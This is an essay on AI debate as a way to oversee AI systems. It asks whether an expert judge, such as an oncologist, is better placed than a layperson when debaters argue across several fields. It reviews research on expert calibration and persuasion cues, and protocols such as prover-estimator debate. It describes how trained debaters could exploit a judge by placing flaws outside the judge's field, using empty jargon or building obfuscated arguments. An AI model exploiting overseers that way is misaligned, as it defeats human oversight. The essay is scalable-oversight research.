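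Reputation may well still have a weak relationship with performance, since nine of the twelve correlations were in the expected direction. The workshops were small, with 13 to 25 participants and five to ten questions each, and with 20 people a correlation has to be about 0.44 to count as significant. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study with 76 participants, found no clear difference in accuracy by job title, age or type of employer. People who had published at least one technical report or paper seemed better calibrated than those who hadn't.

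Burgman and colleagues asked only about subjects within each group's field, so they didn't directly test how experts perform outside it. Their results do show that when an expert and their colleagues agree about the expert's ability, the agreement isn't good evidence that either is right, because both may be relying on the same CV. If reputation is a weak guide to accuracy in an expert's own field, a hospital has little reason to trust it when the expert judges questions from another field.

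### Cooke's test questions

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate experts is to test them. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a widely used method for this. Experts answer questions about the subject and give a range for each answer. Only the organizers know the correct answers, and they then give more weight to the experts who do well.

If an oncologist gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the right answer. If only five do, the oncologist was probably overconfident, since a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is based on this kind of probability. An expert could do well on it by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are and multiplies the two scores.

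A good score on the test questions is evidence of how well an expert will answer other questions only if those resemble the test questions. People who use the method take this seriously. *Attribution of Illnesses Transmitted by Food and Water to Comprehensive Transmission Pathways*, an American study, used 14 test questions on disease surveillance, eating habits and pathogens in food, water and the environment. The organizers also kept experts off the panel for any pathogen with which those experts reported little or no experience. They evidently didn't assume that someone good at estimating illness from one microbe would be good at estimating it from another. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) assessed the World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease, which likewise divided 72 experts among 134 panels.

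An oncologist's excellent score on questions about tumours wouldn't justify giving their opinion extra weight on lead-time bias or cost-effectiveness. The oncologist might be just as cautious on those subjects, but we can't tell from the score whether they have the relevant knowledge.

Hospitals could also test the oncologist on statistics and economics. This would show where their competence ends without relying on them to notice it. But somebody still has to recognize which field a claim belongs to before using the scores, and the debaters can mix several fields in one sentence.

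### Which boundaries experts can see

Experts do seem to notice where their competence ends when the boundary is between named disciplines. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, surveyed 380 Swedish academics with PhDs and 401 students in history, medicine, physics and psychology. Participants estimated how much they knew of all there is to know about various subjects. In their own discipline, the academics put themselves at 30% in one survey and 26% in another, compared with 19% and 16% for the students. In the other three disciplines, the academics said 12% and 8%, and the students said 10% and 9%.

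Having a PhD in one subject apparently didn't make people feel more knowledgeable about the others. A historian who claims to know 8% of everything there is to know about physics doesn't feel like an expert in it, though nobody can check whether 8% is right. The oncologist would presumably also tell the hospital, if asked, that they aren't an economist.

The survey named the disciplines, but a debater doesn't have to. Experts can still recognize another discipline by its unfamiliar vocabulary. An oncologist who reads about an "incremental cost-effectiveness ratio" probably realizes that this is a question for an economist. This signal is less dependable when the new term is made up of familiar words, as the success of "annualized credit" shows.

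A familiar word with a different meaning is harder to notice than an unfamiliar word, because experts who think they know it have no reason to look it up. When statisticians call a result "significant", they mean that chance alone would rarely produce one like it, but an oncologist may take it to mean that the benefit is large enough to matter to patients. Economists include in the "cost" of a screening programme whatever else the hospital could have done with the money, which may matter much more than the price on the invoice.

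Statistical claims in medical papers are probably the hardest for doctors to recognise as outside their field, because everything around them belongs to medicine. Suppose a company gives a drug to people with unusually high blood levels of a tumour marker, and a month later the average level has fallen. To an oncologist this looks like a fact about the drug. But if the marker varies from day to day, some of those people were tested on a high day, and the average would have fallen without treatment, which is another case of regression to the mean.

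In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that even researchers with sophisticated statistical training overrate their understanding of ideas like regression to the mean. They say that statistics courses often mention it but seldom explain it in enough detail, and that scientists still regularly mistake it for a real cause. If they are right, the oncologist's colleagues might not notice the problem either.

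Ballantyne and Dunning point out in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills are less likely to transfer the further people go from their own field. So experts often find it easiest to see that they need help where they have the least skill. An oncologist is probably worse at health economics than at medical statistics, but more likely to admit needing help with the economics.

The premise that experts don't reliably notice where their competence ends is therefore quite plausible for subjects close to their own, but too broad if it also covers obviously foreign ones. In a debate, the opponent can point out a boundary the expert has missed by saying that the marker would have fallen anyway and that this is a point about statistics. A dishonest opponent can also invent a boundary. If the advocate makes a sound argument about how fast a tumour grows, the opponent might insist that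 only a statistician could assess it, and an oncologist trying to be modest might discount one of the few arguments they were qualified to judge.

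## Whether presentation sways experts outside their field

The third premise of the case against a single expert judge is that presentation sways experts outside their field about as much as it sways laypeople. If presentation didn't sway experts, an oncologist who didn't notice that a debate had moved beyond oncology could still be a fairly safe judge, because their errors would be close to random.

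To test whether presentation sways experts outside their field, a researcher would write plain and embellished versions of the same arguments, show them to experts in the field, experts from other fields and laypeople, and compare how much the embellishment changed each group's judgments. The closest existing experiments either leave out one of these groups or don't vary the presentation, so the answer has to come from several partial tests.

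### Why outsiders might rely on cues

The standard theory of when presentation matters is still the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in the 1980s. People judge a message mostly by its arguments when they are willing and able to think it through. Otherwise they rely more on cues, such as the speaker's credentials, the length of the message or how fluently the speaker talks. Most people do both to some degree.

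In an experiment on motivation, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final-year exam. Students heard either strong or weak arguments for the exam, which came from either a national commission led by a Princeton professor or a high school class. The quality of the arguments mattered most when the exam was due to start the next year, while the source mattered more when it was ten years away.

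A debate judge presumably wants to get the answer right, so the ability to evaluate the arguments is a bigger worry than motivation. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a trial in which a scientist testified about whether a chemical had made a worker ill. The scientist's credentials swayed the jurors when the testimony was highly technical, but not when it was simple.

Neither experiment included experts. The theory suggests that an oncologist will judge arguments about tumours on their content and rely more on cues when the subject is statistics. It doesn't imply that the oncologist will rely on cues as much as a layperson does, because an oncologist can usually follow some of the statistics.

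Relying on cues is often sensible. Someone who can't assess an argument about exams has good reason to trust a commission over a group of teenagers. But two AI debaters can both write fluently, at any length and in any technical vocabulary, so a judge can learn very little from these features about which debater is right.

The best-known demonstration with professionals is the Dr Fox lecture. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to give a charming lecture on game theory in medical education, full of invented words and contradictions. The audiences, which included psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers, mostly rated it well. Few of them can have known much game theory, so they were probably experts outside their field. The researchers didn't test a dull version of the lecture, a meaningful one, or an audience of game theorists, so the results don't show how much the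 charm contributed. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the recording to students, who also rated it well but, when asked directly, didn't think they had learned anything. A debate judge could likewise enjoy one debater's style and still vote for the other.

### A meaningless equation

Eriksson ran a better experiment in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He was a mathematician who had moved into social science and thought people there were too easily impressed by mathematics. He asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two studies from 0 to 100, based on their abstracts. One was about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He picked one abstract at random and added a sentence that made no sense in either, containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

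The table shows how much higher people rated whichever abstract had the equation. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
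| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |

A gain of 6.6 points could change which abstract some people preferred, because their ratings of the two were often close. If the gains roughly follow a bell curve, about 62% of the people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences would prefer the abstract with the equation, compared with 50% if the equation had no effect. This shift of 12 percentage points is larger than the 8.6 points Liu and colleagues found when they added rhetoric to AI debates with lay judges, although the two tasks are too different for a close comparison.

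The abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists were closer to their own field than the mathematicians were. Only the equation was outside their expertise, and it still swayed them. An oncologist judging a debate about cancer is in a very similar position when a statistical model comes up. Experience of reading research didn't protect people either, as the effect was at least as strong among those who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

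Everyone Eriksson tested had a postgraduate degree, so the experiment can't show whether a technical cue sways outsiders as much as it would somebody with no higher education. It does support the claim that such a cue sways outsiders more than insiders. The participants with medical degrees are the most relevant to the oncologist, but there were too few of them to tell whether they were more like the scientists or the social scientists. Eriksson also points out that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between fields.

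### Irrelevant neuroscience

In an earlier, similar study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explains nothing further.

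The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more appealing to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. It didn't make bad explanations more appealing to 48 neuroscience experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to them. Experts seemed to be protected within their own field, while students with a little training were not. The study included no experts from other fields.

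In *Critiquing a Classic*, the blogger Neuroskeptic objected that the three groups are hard to compare. The students, for example, saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice or expert saw only one kind.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) later gave the same rating task to 430 people at six levels of expertise, from people who hadn't finished high school to neuroscience professors, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. People with less expertise rated explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise increased.

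People with a degree in the natural sciences were the closest group to out-of-field experts, one level below those with a PhD in neuroscience or a related field. According to the published coefficients, the extra sentence had almost no effect on their ratings, while it raised the ratings of people with other degrees and lowered those of the neuroscientists. But the statistical model assumed that the effect changed by the same amount from each level to the next, so it would have placed the effect on science graduates between the effects on the other two groups regardless of how they actually responded.

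Väth and colleagues also ran a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students, using only the example about knowing a fact. On a scale from −2 to 2, the irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the rating of the bad one. These students were judging psychology from a neighbouring science, and the jargon seems to have put them off. That is encouraging, although the researchers found that results varied a lot between examples.

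Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019) studied expertise more closely, using irrelevant detail from more basic sciences in general. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, so they could generally tell them apart. But these averages don't show whether the experts resisted the irrelevant detail, because a judge can prefer good explanations and still give extra credit for such detail.

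Even among laypeople, the effect may be small. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. The effect was weaker when people gave a jury verdict or rated how convincing something was than when they rated their satisfaction. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments on irrelevant jargon from more basic sciences, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological, and found no such effect. They used materials similar or identical to those in the original research, and suggest that the effect may be changing over time.

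Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested 322 people and found that longer explanations got higher ratings whether or not they mentioned the brain. Debaters can lengthen an argument in any field, so experts judging their own field may be less protected against length than against jargon they can recognize as empty.

### Historians on unfamiliar websites

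Historians who read outside their period still check who wrote a document, as Wineburg found with papers about the Battle of Lexington. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) tested whether this habit protects them online. They asked ten history professors, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge two websites with articles about bullying. One belongs to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other belongs to the American College of Pediatricians, whose few hundred members split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website has an official-looking logo and a motto about what is best for children.

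Wineburg and McGrew gave two points for a specific, correct description of each organisation, one for a vague description and none for a wrong one. The average scores were:

| | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| American College of Pediatricians | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Every fact checker thought the Academy was more reliable than the College. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College. The historians' scores were between 29% and 50% of the way from the students' scores to the fact checkers'. Their lead over the students was statistically significant only for the Academy.

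Wineburg and McGrew's study is one of the few with something like all three groups, and the out-of-field experts ranked between the other two. But it didn't show anyone the College's website without its logo, so it didn't measure how much the presentation mattered. The students were also unusually able, which may have made the gap between historians and laypeople look smaller than it is.

The fact checkers did well because they left the website almost immediately. One spent eight seconds on the College's home page before searching for what other people said about it. The historians tended to stay and read carefully, so they relied mainly on the College's own account of itself. Stanford News (2017) reports that even the historians and students who looked elsewhere often searched badly, for example by clicking on the top results.

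A judge who can read only the transcript of an AI debate cannot check other sources, which the historians could have done but chose not to. The judge can ask who ran a trial, but only the debaters can answer. Letting the judge search the web would help if the judge knows how to search. Searching well seems to be a separate skill, and most of the fact checkers who had it had no degree beyond a bachelor's.

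### Doctors who do the arithmetic

In their survey of American primary care physicians, Wegwarth and colleagues also tested how the choice of statistic affects a decision. The doctors read about hypothetical screening tests for two cancers, called X and Z to hide that both were based on prostate cancer data. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Lead-time bias and overdiagnosis can raise survival rates even when screening saves no lives, so only the fall in deaths was evidence that screening worked. Yet 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend the first test, compared with 23% for the second.

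Many of the doctors had done a calculation, not just reacted to an impressive number. After seeing the survival rates, nearly half of those who thought the test saved lives estimated that it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths for every 1,000 people screened, apparently by subtracting 68% from 99%. In the European trial that supplied the mortality figures, the reduction was about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 over five years, so these doctors' estimates were too high by a factor of more than 700.

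Wegwarth and colleagues think the doctors read the survival rates as if they came from a treatment trial, where subtracting one from the other would make sense. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, the doctors were processing the content but got it wrong because they applied a rule from a more familiar setting. A layperson might not know that rule, so this kind of argument could mislead a doctor more than a layperson, but the survey had no lay group for comparison.

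The doctors then read a short note explaining that better survival doesn't prove that screening saves lives. Three-quarters called it helpful, but 29% said it made them more likely to recommend the test, and only 21% said it made them less likely. A second note, about overdiagnosis, worked somewhat better. After reading it, 40% of the doctors were less likely to recommend the other test and 23% were more likely.

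This makes it less likely that an opponent in a debate can fix the problem by naming the bias. An opponent could do more than the note did, for example by describing patients who all die at 70 and answering the advocate's replies. But an oncologist judging a debate would also hear someone argue against the correction, which the doctors did not.

### Judges outside the law

The most direct evidence on how the same experts judge inside and outside their field concerns political bias, not rhetoric. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) studied 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

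Kahan and colleagues gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public problems about how to interpret a statute, and changed details that should not have affected the answer. In one problem, a police officer disclosed information to a family-counselling centre that was either pro-choice or anti-abortion. Among members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values, 52% thought the officer had broken the law when the centre was pro-choice and 60% when it was anti-abortion. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Law students were only a little less biased than the public.

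But when the researchers asked about contested issues outside the law, such as the risks of climate change, the judges divided along cultural lines, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this kind of bias only when they reason about law.

If presentation works the same way, the third premise is right, but there are two reasons for doubt. Like the participants in the persuasion tournament, the judges had probably formed their views long before, which may not be true of somebody judging a debate. The judges were also given the relevant facts and had a familiar method for solving the statutory problems, while on risk they were only asked for their opinions. They might have done better if they had heard evidence from both sides and had to give a ruling. The results suggest that people don't automatically keep their professional discipline outside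 their profession, but a debate may be more like a courtroom than an opinion survey is.

### Biases that come with expertise

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), by the economist Danielle Li, found that reviewers of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed about projects in their own area and more biased in favour of them. Li studied about 100,000 applications, treating reviewers as close to an applicant's work if they had cited it and judging the quality of proposals by the applicants' later publications. The benefit of the reviewers' extra information slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

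Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found a bias in the opposite direction. They randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals at a leading university, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Perhaps experts see more flaws in work they know well, but are kinder to people whose research they have cited. Neither study included laypeople or varied how well the proposals were written.

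Prestige, one of Petty and Cacioppo's classic cues, also strongly sways experts judging work in their own subject. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior researcher's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only the laureate's name and 48% of those who saw no name.

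An oncologist could therefore be a biased judge even in a debate about oncology. They might favour the type of treatment they use, or the side that cites a famous hospital. An expert from another field may at least have no favourite treatment. Since these biases are systematic, a debater could learn to exploit them as well.

### As much as a layperson?

No experiment reviewed here shows that presentation sways experts outside their field as much as it sways laypeople. Reasonable evidence, mostly from Eriksson's equation experiment, shows that empty technical detail sways them more than it sways insiders. It is doubtful that the same is true of prestige and length, which may sway insiders nearly as much. The results for historians suggest that experts outside their field fall somewhere between insiders and laypeople, while the results for judges' opinions about risk suggest that they are close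 to laypeople. How much presentation sways an expert probably depends on whether the expert's training includes a habit that happens to work on the new material.

Even if the third premise is true, it would also be less worrying if presentation hardly affected laypeople. The failed replications suggest that this may be the case for scientific jargon. They are less reassuring about AI debaters, which can try many kinds of rhetoric and keep whatever works, while psychologists usually test only a sentence or two that they wrote themselves.

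Researchers could settle the question by repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with experts, but they would need many of them. If rhetoric moves laypeople by 8.6 percentage points and out-of-field experts by half as much, an experiment would need about 2,600 verdicts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, judging by the margin of error Liu and colleagues got from 369 people. If each person judged ten debates, and their verdicts were as informative as verdicts from ten different people, the experiment would still need about 260 oncologists.

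Even the weaker claim may be enough to cause trouble, because training rewards embellishments that reliably win only a few extra verdicts. But it isn't enough to show that a single expert may be as exposed to rhetoric as a layperson. That conclusion would have to rest on the debaters' ability to choose which field they argue in.

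## Why a debate across several fields could leave an expert no better placed than a layperson

The fourth premise of the case against a single expert judge is that a debater can make its argument depend on steps outside the judge's field. If so, experts could lose their advantage over laypeople, because the verdict would never depend on the experts' knowledge.

### One flaw in four fields

Suppose the argument for adopting the screening test draws on oncology, statistics, health economics and laboratory science (how well the test detects its target). The argument is false and contains exactly one flaw. A judge votes against the test if they recognize the flaw and for it otherwise. Suppose also, using made-up numbers, that the oncologist recognizes 90% of flaws in oncology and 55% in the other fields, while a layperson recognizes 55% in every field.

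If the flaw is equally likely to be in any of the four fields, the oncologist gives the right verdict about 64% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.55), nine percentage points more than the layperson. But if the advocate puts the flaw outside oncology, the oncologist is right 55% of the time, the same as the layperson.

This result assumes that the advocate knows the judge's field and can choose where the flaw lies, and that none of the judge's skill carries over to other fields.

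An advocate who knows nothing about the judge can only place the flaw at random, so the oncologist's chance of recognizing it returns to 64%. But training can have the same effect as knowing the judge's field. Suppose 70% of the judges in training are oncologists and 10% come from each of the other fields. On average, they recognize a flaw in oncology about 80% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.55) and a flaw in statistics about 59% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.55). Debaters rewarded for winning would learn to keep their flaws out of oncology. If developers drew judges equally from all four fields and hid who was judging, a flaw would be equally risky in every field. However, a judge's questions might reveal their background.

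Debaters can't always choose where the flaw lies. If early treatment doesn't help people with this cancer, the advocate's most obvious false claim would be about oncology. The advocate can avoid that claim by arguing from survival figures, which moves the flaw to statistics. But the opponent can then ask directly whether early treatment works, and the advocate has to concede the point or say something that an oncologist will probably recognize as false. If the advocate chooses where the flaw lies in half of all debates and it falls at random in the rest, the oncologist is right about 59% of the time.

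Historians and psychologists kept some of their skills outside their specialties, so the assumption that no skill carries over is too strong. The table shows what happens if the oncologist recognizes more than 55% of flaws in some or all of the other fields.

| Judge | Flaw at random | Advocate chooses the field |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson: 55% in every field | 55% | 55% |
| Oncologist: 90% in oncology, 55% in each other field | 64% | 55% |
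| Oncologist: 90% in oncology, 65% in each other field | 71% | 65% |
| Oncologist: 90% in oncology, then 75%, 65% and 55% | 71% | 55% |

The oncologists in the bottom two rows have the same average, but only the one whose skill carries over evenly keeps an advantage. An advocate who can choose the field will pick the one where the judge is weakest, so the judge's lowest score matters more than the average. Similarly, an early formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) measures a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The last row seems more realistic than the one above it, since reasoning skills carry over better than factual knowledge and some fields depend more on facts than others.

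An expert's lowest score could even be worse than a layperson's if the expert learned a misleading rule in training, such as subtracting one survival rate from another.

### Choosing between two copies of one model

A judge who can't assess a statistical argument might still be able to tell which debater to trust. An oncologist choosing between two human statisticians could use all five signs Goldman proposed in *Experts* (2001), including credentials and track records.

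Most of these signs are useless when the debaters are copies of one model, because the copies have the same credentials, track record and incentive to win. Carro and colleagues, for example, used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 in their experiments.

The judge could consult ten more copies of the model, but Goldman warns against relying on the number of people who agree when they all take their opinions from one guru. He calls such followers "merely his clones", and the copies almost literally are clones. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the principle behind this warning, that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent. His objection may apply to the copies too, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so ten matching answers would at least suggest that the first wasn't a fluke. They wouldn't show whether the model has a blind spot that every copy shares.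 A debater can also cite agreement among humans, such as the position of a medical society, but a judge who reads only the transcript can't check the claim.

Goldman calls an expert's statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice may not know the vocabulary, or may understand the statement but be unable to check it, as with "the two groups of patients were equally healthy at the start". The same statement can be esoteric to one judge and obvious to another. In the model, the advocate gains by making the false statement one that an oncologist can't check.

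Goldman thinks novices can still learn something from how the exchange goes. An expert who answers every point probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. He is much more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. He also cites Scott Brewer's observation that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in adversarial legal systems. Training a model on verdicts creates a similar incentive, since it rewards whatever makes the model look like the better expert. Such a model will probably have a reply to everything, and an oncologist who doesn't know the statistics can't easily tell a good reply from one that only sounds good.

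Unlike a layperson, the oncologist can at least check what each debater says about tumours. Goldman describes scientists judging one another's authority in this way, by comparing a colleague's opinions with their own. It then seems reasonable to trust the debater who is more accurate about tumours on statistics as well, since people who are careless about one subject are often careless about others.

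But this doesn't work when a debater chooses which field to put its errors in. Suppose half of all arguments for screening tests are false, and the oncologist finds nothing wrong with the oncology in one of them. If flaws fall at random among the four fields, the chance that this argument is false drops from 50% to about 44%. If debaters always put their flaws in the other three, it stays at 50%. An oncologist who then trusts the statistics because the oncology was sound is making a mistake that a layperson can't make, because a layperson can't judge the oncology.

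### Arguments that nobody can check alone

Experts face a version of this problem even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that modern practical arguments span so many specialized fields that no single person can check every step. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, gives the example of choosing shielding for a nuclear reactor, where the premises come from particle physics, the inferences from chemistry and the conclusion from nuclear engineering.

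Nguyen thinks Millgram's most serious worry is about defeaters, the conditions under which an argument fails. For example, a physical therapist recommends an exercise for stiff shoulders, and the patient finds it helpful and teaches it to friends. The therapist's advice was right, but the patient doesn't know that the exercise is useless for stiffness caused by a car accident and harmful to people with a rare nerve problem. Millgram writes that "your confidence should not outrun your ability to catch problems", which would leave people with very little confidence in arguments that cross several fields.

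Spotting a flaw can also require knowledge from two fields. Suppose a trial finds that the screening test prevents a certain number of deaths per 1,000 people, and a health economist applies this rate to the number of patients at the hospital. The calculation is wrong if most of those patients already have regular scans that would find the same cancers. The oncologist knows about the scans but may not realize that the calculation ignores them, while the economist knows what the calculation assumes but doesn't know about the scans. The model assigns every flaw to a single field, so it may overestimate how well judges from all four fields would do.

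Nguyen is more hopeful than Millgram about working out whom to trust. Some fields have a "litmus test", a kind of success that outsiders can recognize. Anyone can test a supposed axe-throwing expert by handing them an axe, and people can trust aeronautical engineers because planes generally don't crash. Screening has no test this simple, because nobody sees which patients would have died without it.

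Nguyen thinks clearer explanations don't solve the problem of defeaters and may make it worse. People who understand another field's concepts may feel in control of the argument without knowing all the exceptions. This is a reason for caution when an AI debater teaches the oncologist some statistics. Nguyen would often prefer to keep the fields apart. A laboratory with a new blood test can send other scientists the result and a list of what might have gone wrong, without asking them to understand the method. A hospital could likewise send each claim to a specialist instead of explaining it to the oncologist.

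In *Resisting the great endarkenment*, Douglas (2018) offers a more hopeful view in reply to Millgram, arguing that experts should have to explain their judgments, at least when outsiders can't easily assess the experts' success. Debate goes further by adding someone whose job is to attack the explanation.

### When the opponent can point to the flaw

Recognizing a flaw is generally easier than finding one, and in a debate the opponent does the finding.

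Debate can also turn a question that the judge can't answer into one that they can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system writes a large piece of code and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library (a package of shared code), and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check which version is in use, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

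This depends on the judge having some ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped AI judges above a certain level of capability, while Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round of debate helped weaker judges more.

When narrowing works, it may help a layperson more than an expert. If a clear explanation from the opponent raised everyone's chance of recognizing a flaw outside their field from 55% to 85%, the oncologist and the layperson would both recognize 85% of the flaws that the advocate puts outside oncology. The expert would still be no better placed than the layperson, but the hospital would have much less reason to worry about that, because both would judge well.

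When an advocate puts the flaw in its argument outside the judge's field, the opponent has to take the dispute there. Some statistical disputes come down to arithmetic that any doctor can do, but others depend on questions such as whether a method of estimating tumour growth still works when the sickest patients drop out of a trial. In those cases, the debate leaves an oncologist judge with a smaller question that they still can't answer.

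### When nobody can find the flaw

An opponent can't point out a flaw it can't find. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, and researchers call arguments that exploit it "obfuscated arguments". Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with an example about prime numbers.

A computer can quickly show that an enormous number isn't prime without finding anything that divides it. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime, splits all the possible divisors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob knows that she must be wrong about at least one range, but finding out which one may be too hard for any computer. So he has to guess, and Alice splits the range he picked into ten more. If only one claim in ten is false each time, his chance of still following a false claim after three rounds is one in 1,000. In the prime-counting game, by contrast,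 Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong, because the theory assumed a perfect debater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and a cost model for the screening programme could easily become one. It might combine hundreds of plausible assumptions about tumours, test results and prices. The opponent might know that the total is wrong, because similar programmes have cost twice as much, but be unable to say which assumption is responsible. A health economist might share the opponent's suspicion, but an oncologist would probably have only the opponent's word that the model contains a mistake, and a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound model.

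Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. Alice, the prover, still splits her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. If she gets the direction right, she earns points in proportion to how far off he was.

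Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains very little. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, he is off by about one point. Hiding a flaw from Bob therefore doesn't help Alice if she can't find it either. In the last round, a human judge settles the claim that remains.

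The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part has probability at most ε of being wrong.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug indicate that it works. Critics would have to discredit a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. In a chain of necessary steps, however, ρ equals the number of steps, because the conclusion fails if any one step is wrong. If a chain has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is certain to fail in the worst case, where no two steps are ever wrong together.

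Unlike a collection of studies, many arguments that cross fields fail if any one of their claims is false. The screening test is worth adopting only if it detects the cancer, early treatment helps, the trial was sound and the price is reasonable. Because the argument depends on all four claims, ρ is already 4 before the debaters divide any of them further. The main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is how many times the debaters divide the argument. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that minimum is 1/256, while the last round is worth up to 1. A signal this weak could easily be lost in the noise of training.

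The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has a similar limitation. It catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ^d, which is one in 64 for the same numbers, so a developer would need about 190 independent runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Alice might find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, such as one based on several independent trials that all counted deaths. But when she can't, crossing more fields makes an honest argument harder to defend.

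### When the judge gets the last claim wrong

These protocols help a debater who can't find a flaw, but not a judge who can't recognize one. The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that always gives the right answer. In prover-estimator debate, the last round compares the estimator's probability with the human's answer. If the human is an oncologist who thinks that better survival proves a benefit, the game rewards debaters for predicting that belief rather than for knowing the statistics.

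Researchers who want to rely on debate are open about assuming good human judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate to support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system will behave safely. A post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with the same title lists good human input as one of the conditions, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. Debate therefore can't be relied on to create the good judgment it needs.

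In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. One is that people can't verify work beyond their expertise, and another is that their judgments are biased and depend on context. An oncologist judging a statistical dispute could easily have both problems.

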